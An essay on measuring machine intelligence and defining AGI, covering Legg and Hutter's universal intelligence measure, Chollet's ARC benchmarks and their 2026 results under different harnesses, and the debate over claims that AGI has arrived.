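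Many variations on one rule give better evidence than a single answer. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles of this kind, each with ten grids to complete. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, completed 63.5 per cent of the grids correctly, but every model got all ten right in fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles. A model with an independent 63.5 per cent chance on every grid would get all ten right in about 1 per cent of puzzles, while one with the same overall score that knew each rule either perfectly or not at all would do so in about 63 per cent. The real figure lies between these, so the models probably mastered some rules and had an unreliable grasp of many others. Some failures may be slips in writing out a grid, since one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. Mondorf and colleagues tested only models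 that anyone can download, so their results do not show how the strongest commercial systems would do.

They also found that the models' internal representations grouped the puzzles mainly by what happens to the objects, such as changing their colour, removing them or moving them, rather than by the designers' concepts, such as "inside and outside". Puzzles with very different rules and settings fell into the same group, so this looks like a genuine abstraction, though not the one the designers had in mind. A mechanistic chauvinist would count the difference against the models. But it doesn't explain their mistakes, because a solver could sort puzzles this way and still apply every rule correctly.

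Examining the inside of a network can sometimes reveal an ability that its test scores don't show. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments on small networks trained to do modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used on a clock face. A network could learn a general method and still do badly on new sums, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered until further training removed them. Millière and Rathkopf also caution that researchers can find a pattern inside a large network that contributes little to what the network does, so finding the right structure does not prove that the network uses it.

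### Knowledge that nobody can put into words

The computer scientist Peter Denning believes that no test of this sort will ever show that machines have human-level intelligence. In his 2026 book *Turing's Mistake*, he argues that people depend on tacit knowledge, which they cannot express in words or symbols. The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five areas of tacit knowledge that he thinks machines cannot learn: common sense, everyday interaction with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and social and historical culture.

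Denning's "representation problem" is that a computer can only work with data and instructions in a physical form it can process, and nobody knows how to put tacit knowledge into such a form. His evidence includes Cyc, the database of common-sense facts that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s. After 40 years it had 25 million entries and still could not give expert systems enough common sense to be experts. Denning also points out that a virtuoso violinist cannot describe to a pupil how to produce beautiful music.

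These examples show that people cannot write down all their knowledge, but a machine may still be able to acquire it in another way. The violinist's pupil learns by practising and being corrected, without a description. A neural network also learns from examples, without anyone writing out what it learns. Language models can now work out who "they" refers to in the sentence about the committee and the parade permit, which takes the kind of common sense that Cyc's builders tried to enter by hand. Denning himself says that neural networks will form their own tacit knowledge, which humans cannot understand. If so, the representation problem does not prevent machines from having tacit knowledge, although theirs may be very different from ours.

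Some of what he describes may well be out of reach for machines. He says that a robot without a biological body could copy a musician but could not grasp how it feels to play. A machine might still reason well without that feeling. French similarly claimed that a being with a different body would have different associations, but he did not take this as a reason to deny that such a being could be intelligent.

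Denning's conclusion is also narrower than the title of his book suggests. He expects networks of machines to develop "their own machine intelligence", and says that their "ways of thinking and problem-solving" look alien to us. If he is right, machines will not think as people do, but he does not say that they will not think at all.

### Humans as the standard for the word

The last argument for a human-like process is about what "thinking" means. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science asks whether the word refers to something humans share with insects, or humans set the standard for it as the Paris bar did for the metre. The comparison with the metre does not by itself exclude machines.

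A defender could strengthen the argument by adapting Wheeler's "reference-fixing" model of intelligence. "Thinking" would then refer to whatever goes on in people when they think, as "water" refers to a liquid with a particular chemistry. A machine with a different process would not be thinking, however good its answers were.

This argument would make the process decisive, but it works only if human thinking has a single underlying nature, as water does, and nobody has found one. People add numbers by counting on their fingers, remembering the answer or working through columns on paper, and all of these involve thinking. Johnson-Laird and Ragni's own account of human reasoning has a quick system and a slow one. The word "thinking" already covers several processes, so a defender of the argument has to say what they have in common that a machine's process lacks. Answering that they all take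 place in a brain would rule out thinking computers by definition. For this reason, Millière and Rathkopf set physical make-up aside and compare only what a system computes and the steps it takes.

The comparison with the metre bar has a similar gap. The bar was metal and stood in Paris, but people knew that only its length mattered, so nobody thought a metre of cloth had to be metal or come from Paris. If we call humans the standard for thinking, we still do not know which human features are essential, like the bar's length, and which are incidental, like its metal. The way people reason about possibilities might be essential to thinking or incidental to it.

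Millière and Rathkopf consider a related objection, that human cognition must be the standard because humans are the only undisputed example of thinkers who use language, and because language models learn from human writing. They agree that research has to start by comparing machines with people. But they borrow from the philosopher Ali Boyle the idea of "investigative kinds", categories that guide what researchers look for at first and that they may revise as they learn more. Scientists similarly stopped using the bar to define the metre in 1960 and now define it by how far light travels in a fixed time, though the metre is still a unit of length.

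## Can intelligence be measured without comparison to humans?

If intelligence had a fixed scale, as length does, researchers would not need people as the standard. IQ tests cannot supply that scale, because they rank people against one another. An early IQ score was a child's mental age divided by their real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old scored 120. Modern scores show where someone stands in a population with an average of 100. If that population included machines, the average would shift with every improvement in technology, as Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence*. They proposed an absolute measure that would put flies, dogs, people and computer programs on one scale.

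### A score over every environment

Legg and Hutter looked for what definitions of human intelligence by psychologists and other experts had in common, and from this they developed their own definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment responds to its actions with observations and a reward, which is a number indicating how good the agent's situation is. Legg and Hutter use rewards because, like animal trainers who use food, they cannot assume that the agent understands instructions.

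In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins, and a player who correctly guesses the number of heads keeps the coins. The player is the agent, the guess is the action and the money is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

An agent's score in one environment, written V, is the total reward it can expect to collect there. Legg and Hutter use only environments where the total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. They include every such environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Games of chance count because a computer can calculate the odds.

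There are infinitely many of these environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of the evidence should be preferred. Nearly everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. A more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, gives the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but gives 58 for k = 5. IQ tests count 10 as correct, so they reward people for preferring the simpler rule.

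To measure simplicity, Legg and Hutter use Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a description of the thing. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. Most irregular strings of that length have no short program. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, which is therefore 2^(−K). The universal intelligence of an agent π is the weighted sum of its scores in all environments μ:

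Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The weights add up to no more than 1, so the total cannot exceed 1 either.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexity K equal to 2, 3 and 5. Agent A does poorly in the two simpler ones and perfectly in the most complex. Agent B does well in the simplest, moderately in the next and earns nothing in the most complex.

| K | Weight | A's expected reward | Added to A's score | B's expected reward | Added to B's score |
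|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | 1.0 | 0.03125 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.106 | | 0.288 |

B scores nearly three times as much as A despite failing completely at something A does perfectly. A perfect result in the environment with K = 5 adds no more to the score than an expected reward of 0.125 in the simplest one. If describing the rules of chess took 1,000 bits, perfect chess would add at most a negligible 2^(−1000) to an agent's score. An agent can earn a good score from complex environments only by doing well in a great many of them.

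Legg and Hutter wanted their measure of intelligence to rank general ability above skill at a single task. Deep Blue plays superb chess but can do nothing else, so it scores very low. A program that records which actions have led to rewards in which situations, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. The highest score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that considers every possible environment and chooses the action with the highest expected reward, though no computer could run it.

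Legg and Hutter do not know where people would rank on their measure. A person should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. They leave open whether some learning programs might score higher than people.

### Why nobody can calculate the score

Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. To be certain that a program is the shortest one for its job, you would have to know what every shorter program does, and there is no general way to tell which of those would run forever. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition rather than a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so they test for as many as they can. Similarly, a tester could generate random programs, use them as environments and weight the results by the programs'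 lengths.

The choice of computer is a more serious difficulty. The shortest program for a task depends on the machine that runs it, so K is relative to some "reference machine". Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. This hardly matters for things that take millions of bits to describe, but the weights are powers of two, so a difference of three bits changes a weight eightfold. If another reference machine gave the environments in the example K values of 5, 3 and 2 instead of 2, 3 and 5, A would score 0.281 and B 0.091, reversing their order.

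Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but admitted in 2007 that they had no elegant solution to the problem of choosing one. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed that for any agent a computer can run, there is a reference machine on which that agent scores almost as high as possible. They also showed that an AIXI agent built for one machine can score almost as low as possible on another, and concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". Someone could still insist on a natural reference machine, but would have to explain what makes it natural, and people tend to call a machine simple when it seems simple to them.

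The measure also covers only agents that pursue rewards. Legg and Hutter accept that something might be intelligent without any goal, but say that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. But a clever animal that isn't hungry may ignore food offered as a reward and score zero, even though its behaviour at other times gives plenty of evidence of its intelligence. A low score may therefore show only that an agent does not want the reward, just as failing the Turing test may show only that a machine will not pretend to be human.

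Legg and Hutter's measure does not depend on how an agent produces its behaviour. They say they would call even a gigantic lookup table intelligent if it could solve a huge range of problems, so someone who denies that Block's table thinks will not accept their score as a measure of thinking.

### Tests for animals, people and machines

The Spanish computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has spent more than two decades trying to turn these ideas into tests that examiners can use. His C-Test, from the late 1990s, looks like part of an IQ test. The subject continues a series such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m) or fills a gap in one. But Hernández-Orallo calculated the difficulty of each question instead of counting how many people got it wrong. He replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a variant by Leonid Levin that also counts a program's running time, which makes it computable. He also chose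 questions whose intended answer is much simpler than any alternative, so the choice of reference machine matters less. People who took the test got what Legg and Hutter call intuitively reasonable results.

Legg and Hutter's main criticism of the C-Test is that it is passive, because the subject only spots patterns and never has to act to find something out. Hernández-Orallo and the Australian computer scientist David Dowe responded in *Measuring Universal Intelligence* (2010) with an "anytime" test, in which the subject interacts with a series of environments. The test starts with very simple environments, moves to more complex ones when the subject does well and returns to simpler ones when it does badly. The examiner can stop at any time and get an estimate, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also exclude environments that reward every action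 equally, because under Legg and Hutter's original formula an agent that did nothing could earn credit in an environment that always gave the maximum reward. They balance the remaining environments so that random behaviour earns no reward on average.

Hernández-Orallo later made this part of a wider programme called universal psychometrics, which would measure the mental abilities of any system that interacts with its surroundings, whether animal, human, machine or a group of them. Examiners would keep the task the same but adapt its presentation to each subject. A rat might get food where a person gets points, and its version of the task might use odours, since rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through other senses.

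In an early trial in 2011, Javier Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave a prototype of a test designed to avoid using people as the standard to a group of people and to Q-learning, a simple program that keeps running estimates of which actions bring reward. The people and the program scored about the same. Perhaps the environments were too simple to separate them, or perhaps people are worse at unfamiliar, meaningless tasks than they assume. Most readers will favour the first explanation because they are already sure that a person is more intelligent than Q-learning, but they are then using people as the standard for checking the test.

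### Chollet's measure

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet rejected the idea of a universal scale and distinguished intelligence from skill. A programmer can give a system almost any skill by writing in the answers or letting it practise without limit, so the skill reflects that knowledge and practice more than the system's ability to learn. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. An ordinary benchmark would score them equally, but Chollet would call the first far more intelligent.

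Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. For each task, his formula measures how far the system had to generalise beyond what it already knew, then divides this by the sum of its prior knowledge and experience. A system therefore scores higher if it reaches the same skill with less prior knowledge and experience. Block's lookup table has almost no intelligence on this measure, because its programmers supplied all of its skill in advance. But the formula relies on program length, so nobody can apply it directly to a person or a language model.

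Chollet then argues that any such measure needs human-like starting knowledge as its reference. Part of his argument is that no system, humans included, learns everything efficiently, so "general" always means general over some range of tasks. Human intelligence suits the problems that humans meet. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page, but they do worse than a very crude rule of thumb at finding the longest one.

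The other step is to compare fairly how efficiently two systems learn, which requires giving them the same starting knowledge. Nobody can remove the knowledge humans are born with, so the tasks should depend on that knowledge and as little else as possible. Chollet takes his list of this knowledge from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, whose theory of "core knowledge" holds that infants have basic expectations about objects, agents, number and space.

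Fairness is a good reason to use human starting knowledge when comparing machines with humans, but it does not show that every measure must do so. A comparison of machines with octopuses could use tasks based on what octopuses know at birth. Because no learner is good at everything, a measure has to cover some chosen range of tasks, but the human range is only one choice. Chollet recommends it because humans are the only broadly general intelligence we know and because he wants to build machines with a similar kind of generality. A system that started without the idea of a lasting object would do badly on his tasks for that reason, even if it learned very fast.

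### From grid puzzles to games

Chollet's 2019 paper came with a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. As in the ConceptARC puzzles, the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. Progress was slow at first. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles, and the best result in the foundation's 2024 competition was 53.5 per cent. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025. People took about 300 seconds on average to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

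The foundation, which Chollet started with the businessman Mike Knoop, now believes that developers trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, deliberately or not. It noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, when reasoning about a grid of numbers, matched the numbers to the right colours although nobody had told it how they corresponded. A high score from a model that has practised on millions of similar puzzles shows skill, but under Chollet's measure the examiner must discount skill that came from practice.

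ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games designed by the foundation's own studio, 110 of which are private. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. A player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last move, and nothing changes between moves. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim, so the player has to experiment to work out what the objects do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win. The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier.

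The designers allowed only core knowledge, such as the expectation that objects persist, bounce and fall, or that some pursue goals. They banned letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go". So that luck would not be enough, they required that random play win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, except in the tutorial.

### How people enter the score

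A player's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it needs to finish each level the first time it plays a game. The foundation divides the human baseline by the player's number of actions and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, unfinished levels score zero, and a cap limits the credit for beating the baseline. Reasoning steps that do not change the game do not count as actions.

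To set the baseline, the foundation invited members of the public to 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco, where 486 people tried 414 candidate games. Ten people played each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it.

The foundation's conclusion that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games is true in the sense that some people solved each one. A typical person would not score 100 per cent, because the baseline counts only people who finish. Suppose five people out of ten finish a level, in 20, 25, 30, 40 and 60 actions. The baseline is 30. The slowest finisher scores 25 per cent and the five who gave up score nothing, so the ten people average less than 50 per cent, even with extra credit for the two fastest.

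Earlier versions of the test had the same problem. The online post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the original private puzzles. In an independent study of 1,729 people recruited online, the average was 64 per cent on the public evaluation puzzles. Because the puzzles were different, the gap cannot be attributed entirely to the people, but "human level" clearly depends on who takes the test.

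Human performance also influenced which games the foundation kept. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the previous year's competition, describes every version of ARC as "easy for humans, hard for AI". A benchmark built to fit that description will show machines behind people at release, however the two compare overall. It is useful for finding what machines still cannot do, but its first scores are a biased sample of the differences between people and machines.

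### GPT-6 Astra and later results

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best score by a leading model was 0.5 per cent, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, two newer models scored only 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. Within months scores were far higher, and they depended heavily on the harness, the software between the model and the game.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. In the standard one, a model keeps only the notes it writes after each move and loses the rest of its reasoning. The "provider adapter" uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the hidden reasoning between moves and condense the record when it gets too long. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9 per cent with the adapter, at about $19,000. Even when set to do no extra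 reasoning, Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter.

These are the main scores on the semi-private games, in per cent:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

The last three rows come from the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026, which Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. Many people first saw Astra's 99.9 per cent next to the 7.8 per cent of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the first figure is from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, is still very large.

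The adapter seems to give the fairer comparison with people, because the human players who set the baseline did not forget their line of thought after every move. OpenAI had made this case before Astra in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reported that preserving Sol's reasoning and condensing long records roughly tripled the model's score. With these settings, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Low scores under the standard harness therefore partly reflect lost reasoning and records, the kind of hidden obstacle that Millière and Rathkopf warn about.

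ARC Prize defends the standard harness on different grounds. The harness gives every company's model the same conditions, which is a good reason to use it to compare models with one another. The foundation also believes that a future AGI should be able to win without special help, but this is an expectation of machines, and no person had to meet the same condition. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

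Help tailored to particular games can inflate a score. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a harness that researchers at Duke University built after studying three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another it scored 0 with or without the harness. The researchers had supplied a strategy that suited only some games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an openly available model, that scored 75.56 per cent on a competition's public leaderboard while running offline on a single graphics processor. That is impressive for so little hardware, but the system was made for these games, and the foundation does not treat such scores as a measure of general intelligence.

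With the adapter, Astra also beat the human baseline on the foundation's measure of learning. At its highest effort setting, it used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more actions than people even once they could win. Astra wrote compact notes on the rules of each game in its own shorthand and planned from those.

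The action count leaves out how much money a run costs and what the player knew beforehand. Astra's best run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses. Chollet's formula divides by prior knowledge as well as experience, and a language model trained on an enormous amount of text has far more prior knowledge than any person. The designers sensibly try to make that knowledge useless by inventing unfamiliar games, but they can't be sure they succeeded.

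ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most situations people face. The human baseline is also no longer informative for the strongest models. A model that matches people on every level and one that needs half as many actions both score about 100 per cent, because the scale stops there. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

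### Has any usable test done without people?

ARC-AGI-3 could drop some of its references to people fairly easily. Besides the human baseline, the foundation estimates an "optimal playthrough" for each game, the fewest actions that could win it if the player already knew the rules. Scoring machines against this estimate would give humans no special place on the scale, and the scale could still measure progress after a machine overtook them. However, no newcomer could get full marks, because exploring to learn the rules takes extra actions. The games would also still depend on knowledge that humans start with.

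Some tests already score machines without human results. In one, a program compresses a body of text into as few bits as possible. Good compression requires good prediction, and predicting text well requires knowledge of grammar, the subject and the likely course of an argument. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed the test as a replacement for the Turing test, and Hutter has sponsored a prize for compressing 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. The test needs no human judge. When Legg and Hutter wrote, the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English and people about 1, but the test doesn't require the human figure. The text is written by humans, though, so a highly intelligent thinker who had never seen human writing would compress it badly.

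Hernández-Orallo's C-Test comes closer, because a calculation sets the difficulty of its questions. But the series a, d, g, j is simple only for someone who knows the order of the alphabet. An examiner could remove that obstacle by teaching the order first or by using other symbols.

Legg and the computer scientist Joel Veness went furthest in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They generated random programs in a tiny programming language, used them as environments and averaged the rewards that each of several learning programs earned. This is a usable test in which neither the tasks nor the scale comes from people, and the more sophisticated learners generally scored higher than the simpler ones. But Legg and Veness had to choose the programming language, which is the reference-machine problem again, and they tested only artificial agents that were easy to connect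 to such environments.

Their test also has a practical weakness, because nobody knows whether a high score would predict success at anything people care about, such as proving a theorem or repairing an engine. IQ tests became accepted partly because they predict how well children will do at school. A human-free test needs a comparable check, and the obvious ones involve human tasks or a judgement that one agent is plainly cleverer than another. Using such a check would not make people the standard for every mind. Similarly, the makers of early thermometers relied on the human sense of warmth at first, but later trusted the instruments when the two disagreed. Researchers do not yet trust any intelligence test that much, and when a simple program kept pace with people in the 2011 trial, the result raised doubts about the test.

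## Does the dispute over general intelligence depend on the human standard?

Most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), including the earliest, compare the machine with people. In 1997 the physicist Mark Gubrud described systems usable in industry or war wherever "a human intelligence would otherwise be needed", a definition quoted by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper, and in about 2002 a group of researchers that included Shane Legg invented the term again. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), whose title asks why people still won't call GPT-6 AGI, recounts that the group needed a name for a book about machines with general abilities. By then people were using "artificial intelligence" for chess programs and spam filters.

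Gubrud had in mind machines that could take a person's place, while Legg's group wanted a word for machines with a wide range of abilities. Current definitions mix the two ideas, and none of them defines thought.

### How the definitions use people

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, matching people at most paid work is necessary but not sufficient, because the system must also do better than they do, with little supervision. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, an essay on what would count as AGI's arrival, points out that the conditions do not include consciousness, emotion or human ways of thinking.

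No human being would meet OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence. A good surgeon, for example, does not also outperform most plumbers, translators and accountants at their own jobs. The definition describes a replacement for much of the workforce, which is sensible for a company to plan for, but it is a poor account of an individual person's general intelligence.

Google DeepMind's 2023 paper, which METR summarises, uses a more graded human standard, with five levels of AGI. The lowest, "Emerging", is for systems that match unskilled humans at non-physical tasks, and the higher levels compare systems with more skilled people. Matching unskilled people is therefore sufficient only for the lowest level. In a 2025 statement, DeepMind used a single threshold, describing AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". On that wording, matching people at most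 cognitive tasks is both necessary and sufficient.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the most exact standard, which requires an AGI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing a century of mental tests to see which abilities go together. The list has ten domains, each worth 10 points, and a score of 100 per cent means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 4 out of 10 for working memory, and none for storing new information in long-term memory.

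Matching a well-educated adult is again both sufficient and necessary for general intelligence, but the match must now hold in every domain. A deaf professor would lose points on speech recognition and keeping a beat, and so score below 100 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues say they mean abilities that well-educated people frequently have. This reasonably describes a typical educated adult, but requiring all of these abilities for general intelligence would exclude some people who obviously have it.

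The total also depends on the weights. GPT-5 would get 90 per cent if only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning counted, and 35 per cent if only the other six domains did. Multiplying the ten scores together instead of adding them would give zero, because GPT-5 scored zero for memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues for penalising such gaps because a person with an extreme deficiency in one domain usually has trouble functioning. Whether the same holds for machines is an open question. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this family of definitions with specifying exactly which humans it means, but adds that researchers should disclose how they adapt and weight the tests.

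Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, calls the comparison with human performance intuitive but anthropocentric and hard to quantify, and instead defines intelligence as the ability to adapt. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and some more. He still uses a human standard for AGI, which he defines as a system that "adapts at least as generally as a human scientist". Such a system would have to plan and perform useful experiments and learn about cause and effect, but it would not have to talk or make mistakes as a scientist does.

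Bennett's way of ranking systems leaves many pairs unranked. If a machine can prove theorems that no scientist can, but spoils an experiment that any scientist could run, neither the machine nor the scientist is more adaptable, because neither can do everything the other can. Taken literally, Bennett's condition for AGI would rule the machine out because of that one experiment, however many theorems it proved.

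| What AGI must do | Is matching people sufficient? | Is matching people necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Outperform people at most economically valuable work | No | Yes, for most such work |
| Be as capable as people at most cognitive tasks | Yes | Yes, for most tasks |
| Reach one of five levels | Depends on the level | Yes, to a standard that rises with the level |
| Match a well-educated adult in ten domains | Yes | Yes, in every domain |
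| Adapt as generally as a human scientist | Yes, in adaptability | Yes, in adaptability |

### The argument that it is already here

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment arguing that current AI has human-level general intelligence. It was by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the Turing tests). The philosophy news site Daily Nous quotes the main steps of the argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think people can recognise clear cases. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator does not, although it is far better at sums.

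Chen and colleagues argue, much as Turing did, that people infer others' understanding from conversation and problem-solving, not from inspecting their minds, and that the same rule should apply to machines. Erika Johnson, in UC San Diego's account of the comment, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes olympiad gold medals and solving doctorate-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which very few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues judged that the best language models had already reached the first two.

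So they consider performing as well as an individual human sufficient for general intelligence. They deny that a machine must resemble a human in other ways, and often argue this using a person or an imagined being that lacks the feature. The physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, so general intelligence does not require movement. People have false memories and assert them confidently, so a model's false statements do not disqualify it. An oracle that answered every question correctly, but only when asked, would be intelligent without setting its own goals.

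Much depends on which tasks count as cognitive. In the Daily Nous discussion, Daniel Story objects that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then call it anthropocentric bias when critics mention things humans do with their bodies. They could reply that controlling a body is not a cognitive task, but then they need an account of which tasks are. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, complains that they give none, and adds that the definition is circular if cognitive tasks are simply those that take intelligence. This criticism of the definition is fair, but it does not affect the comparison between a machine and a person on tasks that everyone agrees are cognitive, such as proving a theorem.

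Other critics deny that human-level performance is sufficient. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing in the Daily Nous discussion, compares judging a machine by its behaviour to judging an apple by its looks. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but a glance would not be enough if the shopper learned that many people had spent years making things that look like apples. Maudlin argues that a computer's not having grown up or gone to school is likewise relevant evidence, and that considering it is not bias. This evidence matters, but it can only reduce the weight of the machine's behaviour. How much it does so depends on the disputed question of whether a machine could produce all of that behaviour without thinking. Maudlin cites Block's lookup table to show that one could, at least in principle.

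Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, argues that language models are less mysterious than people because engineers designed them to predict the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this known mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, without any intelligence. On this view, establishing AGI would require evidence that the known mechanism cannot fully account for the system's behaviour. No designed machine could meet this requirement, because its mechanism produces everything it does. The requirement would also make the case for human intelligence depend on our ignorance of the brain, yet people would still be intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained the brain as completely.

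Feser reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with stage magic. The audience knows that sleight of hand, however convincing, cannot be real magic, because it is the wrong kind of method. He says that computers likewise respond only to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. This is Searle's argument, and the systems reply applies here too. Chen and colleagues should also answer Feser's point that, if intelligence need not look exactly as it does in humans, there should be some criterion for deciding when a system is too different to count.

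The reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, relies less on philosophy. They argue that researchers originally used "AGI" to mean robust competence that carries over to new situations, and that high scores on well-known tests are poor evidence of it. In one example, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The models often gave the same ratings as people, but they issued confident verdicts on mixed or incomplete evidence where people often withheld judgement. A test that compared only the ratings would have missed this difference. The example is a good reason to examine behaviour more widely, and it does not assume that a machine has to reason like a person.

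*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post replying to the comment, objects to the question itself. It argues that human-level intelligence is "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so a machine can have it in one sense and lack it in another.

### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to the AGI era. A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally announcing that it had achieved AGI. According to Huxiu, Brockman answered that the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a concept in the company's mission. Elsewhere he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him more cautiously, saying that people may look back in a few years and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this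 model. Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived.

The AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test. It says that no test for AGI is generally accepted, and sets Astra's results beside the many tests that people have proposed. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. Astra scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, which covers complex professional work, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which 吴 describes as closer to real office work.

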